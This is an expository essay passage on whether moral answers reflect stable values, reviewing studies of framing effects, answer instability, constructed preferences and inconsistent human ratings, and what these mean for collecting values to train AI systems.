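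Counting how many people mention a view is a poor way to measure how many hold it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a fifth of respondents voiced concern about AI displacing workers, but others may have been worried without mentioning it. Anthropic recommends confirming such findings with surveys that ask about the topic directly.

Interviews of any size also record only what people say about themselves. In the test with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks instead of doing tasks for them. In records of conversations with Claude, the share that involved this kind of help was 47%. This difference doesn't prove that the professionals were wrong, because the two groups were different and people may edit Claude's work after a conversation ends. Interviewing more professionals wouldn't show whether their descriptions were accurate.

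AI interviewers could be most useful for testing framing effects. A researcher could have the AI give half the participants the café story and the other half the same facts without the story, then ask everyone the same follow-up questions in the same order. If the AI chose its own follow-ups, the two groups might have different conversations, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the story or the conversation had changed their answers.

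## If the answer depends on the question, which answer is the person's value?

Suppose a researcher goes on to ask the café respondent whether Jon should get $15 less than an equal share of the $90 in the tip jar. She says no, which gives him $45. Later the researcher asks whether Mara should give Jon $15 of the money her hours earned. The respondent says no again, which leaves him with $30. Both questions offered her the same choice between giving Jon $45 and giving him $30.

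She may have a settled view and have made a mistake on one of the questions. Or she may have had no view until the researcher asked, and formed a different one each time. She may also have inferred something from each question about how this café usually shares tips, in which case both answers could be reasonable. Or her value might be whatever she would say once she noticed that the two questions are the same.

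Watching what she does as a manager would show what she will make sacrifices for, but it wouldn't settle which answer is her value, because real situations also frame choices. In a café that already divides tips by hours worked, for example, an equal split looks like a gift from Mara.

### How much answers change by themselves

People sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same, so a researcher can attribute only changes beyond that baseline to the frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that about one rating in seven crosses the middle of the scale within roughly a week. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Rehren (2020) tests whether this happens only with strange dilemmas by comparing them with ordinary moral statements. One such statement is that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor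 children inherit nothing. The comparison uses data that Peter Hatemi and colleagues had collected from 127 people.

| What people judged | Time between answers | Answers that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas (241 people) | 6–8 days | 14%, then 12% |
| Moral statements (127 people) | About 2.5 years | 13–20%, depending on the topic |
| The same statements | About 1 year | 10–15% |

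Answers to the dilemmas were at least as stable as answers to the statements. People reversed their answers about as often over a week as over a year or more. This comparison is rough because the people and questions differed, but it suggests that most changes are fluctuations around a view rather than gradual changes of mind.

The direction of the changes points the same way. If someone's rating of a dilemma rose between the first and second rounds, it tended to fall again by the third. The slope relating the two changes was −0.39. Suppose each rating contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and people's real views shift between rounds with variance $\tau^2$. The expected slope is then

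$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The slope would be 0 if every change lasted and −0.5 if every change were error. Under this simple model, a slope of −0.39 means error accounts for about 78% of the variation in people's changes.

How often people reversed their view depended on the dilemma. Only 6% reversed their view on a surgeon killing one patient to give organs to five, compared with 20% on diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one.

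### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each description listed eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions.

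On average, people chose differently from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two easy pairs, in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

The 20% is higher than it sounds because the researchers compared each answer with the person's own most common one. Somebody who answered by tossing a coin would differ from their most common answer only 34% to 38% of the time, depending on the number of sessions. However, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients each time, so some of the changes may be order effects.

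People who used more features in their decisions were less consistent, and so were people who took longer to answer. Others relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for this shift. These people may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values. Or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers would be the better guide. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

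Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and on how similar the decision rules inferred from their different sessions were. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a single model trained on everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points.

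People who finished all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by how much each had influenced them. The researchers compared these statements with weights inferred from the participants' choices. For the scores, people with the most consistent answers had the largest gap between stated and inferred weights. They seem to have relied on a few features but reported being influenced by more. The difference between groups was borderline for the scores (p = 0.05) and not significant for the rankings or written descriptions of strategy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who choose consistently can also describe how they choose.

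The inferred weights aren't necessarily the person's values either. Someone may care about a patient's criminal record but use it only to break ties, so it rarely affects her choices and gets a low weight. An AI system built on what she said would give the record more influence than her choices did. If she thinks she should have paid it more attention, she might even want that.

### A stable value and noisy answers

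The case for a stable value rests mainly on results like Rehren's. Each answer can be treated as a sum:

$$\text{answer} = \text{value} + \text{effect of the frame} + \text{random error}$$

Averaging many answers removes most of the random error. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed harm ratings in which people judged two requests for help finding security flaws in an app, one mentioning a "security researcher" and the other a student of penetration testing. About 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart, yet the group averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, notes that it measured the stability of each person's answers and not of the pooled judgement.

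Averaging over more people doesn't remove an effect that pushes most of them the same way. The two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and recruiting more raters would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely. A researcher could average across the two wordings, but would then have to decide how much weight each deserves, and nothing in the data shows which weighting is neutral. If one question about the tips gives Jon an average of $42 and another gives him $34, equal weights produce $38, while giving the first question three times the weight produces $40.

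Framing can also change how strongly a person holds a view without changing which side they take. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that even if framing rarely changes which intuitions people have, its effect on the strength of those intuitions still matters. This is important for AI training, where ratings of 55 and 95 can have very different effects on a model.

### Preferences formed while answering

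A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering rather than retrieves from memory. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to develop this idea, and in 1971 they reported the reversals between choosing and pricing bets described earlier. Most of the reversals went the same way, whereas random error would produce them about equally often in both directions.

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the constructive view with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On this view, a person answering an unfamiliar question is like the third umpire, because they form the value while answering.

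*Moral preference reversals* reports similar results for moral judgements, from six studies with 719 people in total. Participants judged two acts, one that killed a person directly to save many others and one that killed a person indirectly to save only a few. When people judged the acts separately, they rated the direct killing as worse. When they saw both together, they rated the indirect killing as worse. A plausible explanation is that people find it hard to judge whether a number of lives is large without something to compare it with. Neither way of asking is obviously right, and a researcher who used only one wouldn't discover the reversal.

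But people don't construct their answers from nothing. In Rehren's experiment, ratings of the same dilemma in the first two rounds correlated at 0.67 on average. If people had made up unrelated answers each time, the correlation would have been close to zero. Hardly anybody changed their mind about the surgeon. The constructive view is therefore most convincing for questions that are new to people or on which several of their values conflict. Even there, the values may be stable while the way people combine them changes.

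The constructive view also doesn't determine which of the constructed answers to use. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that researchers should work less like archaeologists uncovering a value and more like architects helping people build one they can defend. That makes the researcher partly responsible for the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI systems that interact with people over long periods. It proposes measuring how interfaces and elicitation methods change people's preferences, but acknowledges that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements.

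### Frames that carry information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the glass was full earlier. They called this information leakage. Two descriptions are equivalent for a listener only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant.

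The questions about tips leak information in this way. "$15 less than an equal share" suggests that the café normally splits tips equally, while "the money her hours earned" suggests that it normally divides them by hours worked. Someone who thinks a café should stick to its usual rule could say no to both questions without changing her values. Patients can draw similar conclusions from a doctor's words, because a doctor who talks about survival may be recommending the operation.

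In most experiments, though, people would be wrong to infer anything from the wording, because researchers choose it at random. So people could reason sensibly and still give answers that don't reflect what they want. Information leakage also explains some framing effects better than others. For example, it is hard to see what people learn about pulling a switch from having just read about pushing a man. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of such scenarios affects even philosophers' answers.

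Demaree-Cotton applies the idea to moral dilemmas in which the person who must act is either "you" or somebody called Jim. She argues that this change isn't neutral, because respondents know their own motives and abilities but not Jim's. Her explanation is complicated by an experiment in her review, in which Kevin Tobia and two colleagues asked people whether they, or Jim, would be morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes about themselves and 53% about Jim. Among philosophers, 36% said yes about themselves and 9% about Jim. If both groups were responding to information in the word "you", they must have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

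Researchers can test for leakage by stating the missing fact. Suppose both questions said that the café has no usual rule. If the respondent then stopped contradicting herself, her original answers probably reflected different beliefs rather than different values.

### What she would endorse after reflection

A researcher could also show the respondent both her answers, explain that they conflict and ask which she wants to keep. On this view, her value is the answer she would stand by after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Philosophers have developed more demanding versions, such as Peter Railton's (1986) suggestion that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want.

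This view explains better than the others why people often regard their own earlier answers as mistakes. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke the rules they had picked and they could reconsider, many changed their choices to fit the rules. However, the experiment was about money, and the rules were fairly uncontroversial. The respondent may agree at once that her two answers conflict and still not know which to give up.

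Reflection can also have framing effects, because the person leading it decides which arguments come up and in what order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants showed the same order effects when they had to stop and think. Critics of Railton's view, such as Connie Rosati, have also doubted that one person could take in all the relevant experiences without becoming someone else, whose preferences might no longer be the original person's.

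Some AI researchers use a modest version of this approach. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model prompts users to reflect before it records their preferences. The paper assumes that reflection turns vague values into concrete preferences, which combines this view with the constructive one. The moral graph described earlier also relies on reflection, because people must judge which values are wiser. In both cases, a language model that guides people's reflection could also influence what they conclude.

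### Do framing effects discredit moral intuitions?

Philosophers have used the same evidence to ask whether people should trust their moral intuitions at all. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, from *Framing moral intuitions* (2008), has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, they aren't justified in holding them without support from other beliefs.
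2. An intuition is unreliable wherever the framing of a case can change it.
3. Framing can change people's moral intuitions in a wide range of cases.
4. People ought to be aware of this.
5. So in all those cases, a moral intuition isn't justified unless other beliefs support it.

He argues against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. An intuitionist might say this about the belief that it is wrong to torture a child for fun.

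Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. A small framing effect doesn't make a judgement unreliable, just as an occasional misreading doesn't make a person's eyesight unreliable. She therefore limits the second premise to cases where the frame is sufficiently likely to determine the judgement. The third premise then needs evidence about how often frames determine judgements, which she estimates is about 20% of the time. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't set an exact limit but suggests that a 45% chance of error is too high.

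If exactly one of the two answers is correct and both frames are equally common, a judgement that changes with the frame is wrong about half the time. Her figure of 20% then means that framing makes about 10% of judgements wrong, well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. But the other 80% are only stable under that change of frame, and a stable judgement can be false. The framing evidence therefore sets a minimum for the error rate, but not a maximum.

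Demaree-Cotton also considers the effect of several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, the chance that at least one would determine it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She knew of no research on how moral frames combine, and some might cancel each other out.

The third premise also depends on which intuitions researchers have tested. Most of the experiments used unusual dilemmas designed to be hard. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, so these results may exaggerate its effect on everyday moral beliefs. Even for the problems researchers chose, McDonald and colleagues found a modest corrected average effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed the same people different frames in their own experiment and concluded only that some moral judgements are unreliable.

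The fourth premise seems too demanding for people who have never heard of this research. In a 2011 version, Sinnott-Armstrong limits the argument to informed adults and compares moral beliefs to wine. If you know only that 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California, you should think it 60% likely that the wine in your glass does, unless you learn something more about it. Likewise, he argues, someone who knows that many moral beliefs are false should doubt each of her own until she has a reason to think it is better than average. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents this reasoning as a dilemma. If we have no reason to think a belief is reliable, it isn't justified, and if we do have one, Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the belief's justification depends on that reason.

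The comparison with wine requires knowing how many moral beliefs are false, and nobody knows that. Estimating it from trolley problems would be like estimating California's share from one unusual shop. Demaree-Cotton also answers the second half of the dilemma. Learning that framing effects are weak removes an objection to trusting the intuition that pulling the switch is wrong, but it isn't evidence that the intuition is true, so the belief isn't inferred from it.

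This sceptical argument is about whether moral beliefs are justified. A person can hold a value firmly without any justification for it, so the argument matters most to developers who treat people's answers as evidence of what is right, and less to those who only want to know what people care about.

### When is a rating a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these ideas to RLHF. They argue that before developers decide how to combine people's ratings, they should ask whether the ratings are preferences at all. They describe four types of response:

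| Type | Example from one rater | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but answers anyway | Rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret it cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | Rated a response that merely repeated the user's words 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
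| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | Rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a person answers similarly at different times, under equivalent wordings, with the options in a different order, and across different questions about the same value. But two raters can pass every test and still understand the question differently, for example if one consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other consistently takes it to mean comforting.

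The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% (a single case) as genuine. The classification depended heavily on the topic. The researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar remarks counted as non-attitudes. PRISM participants could also see several responses side by side, so they might reasonably score the same greeting differently depending on the other responses shown.

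Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This comes from PluriHarms, the dataset with the reactor requests. But "inconsistent" here doesn't mean that people gave different answers to the same request. The researchers sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

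$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that someone rates requests on the same theme alike. But requests on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose two people rate five requests about privacy, ranging from a question about how schools store grades to a plan for publishing someone's address. The first gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, and the second gives 5, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are about 0.01 and 1.3. The second person looks far less consistent but may be reading more carefully.

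Some of the "consistent" raters may have been condemning whole topics, which could also explain why that half judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency.

The 18.6% also depends on how the researchers removed people. They kept the half of raters with the lowest ratios, then repeatedly drew groups of five and took a majority vote. Seventeen verdicts changed compared with using everybody. Eleven changed when they kept only the other half, so some of the changes may come from using fewer or different people. Removing a random half would be a better comparison. The researchers don't say how many requests these counts are out of, so the percentage is hard to check. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but 18.6% of the original labels weren't necessarily wrong.

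Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that developers can add more realistic error to their statistical models. They reply that no such model can recover a preference from someone who doesn't have one. They also consider the objection that errors average out in large datasets. Their data partly support this, since two of the three pairs of equivalent requests had nearly identical averages, but the reactor pair didn't. They accept that human ratings may become less important in AI training, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better models.

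The cost of repeating ratings is a weaker objection. In a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% of them would add $250. Those repeats would be enough to find people who answer almost at random, though not to detect most framing effects.

### Collecting values for an AI system

Each position gives different advice to a developer who has the respondent's two answers about the tips:

| If her value is | The developer should | Main risk |
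|---|---|---|
| Stable but hidden by error | Ask several times in several wordings and average the answers | The choice of wordings decides the average |
| Constructed while answering | Report the range of answers and the question behind each | The AI system still has to do something |
| Stable but applied to different information | Choose the wording that fits the situations the system will face, and defend that choice | The developer's assumptions pass for the public's values |
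| What she would endorse on reflection | Show her both answers and let her revise them | The explanation steers her |

A developer can run a small pilot to see which position fits a particular question, rather than choosing one in advance. One group would answer the same question twice, and a second group would answer it in two wordings. If 12% of the first group and 14% of the second change their answers, and the averages stay the same, most of the inconsistency is random error and averaging is reasonable. If 30% of the second group change their answers, mostly in the same direction, the wording is having an effect. The developer can then ask what people assumed, state any missing facts and try again.

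If the effect remains, the developer can show people both wordings in random order and ask which answer they want to keep. If most people settle on the same answer in either order, there is a good case for using it. If their choice depends on the order, the developer should report the range of answers. A system that advises cafés could then describe both ways of splitting the tips and let Mara and Jon choose. When a system has to pick one option itself, as in allocating a kidney, somebody has to choose the rule and take responsibility for it, because people's answers don't determine one.
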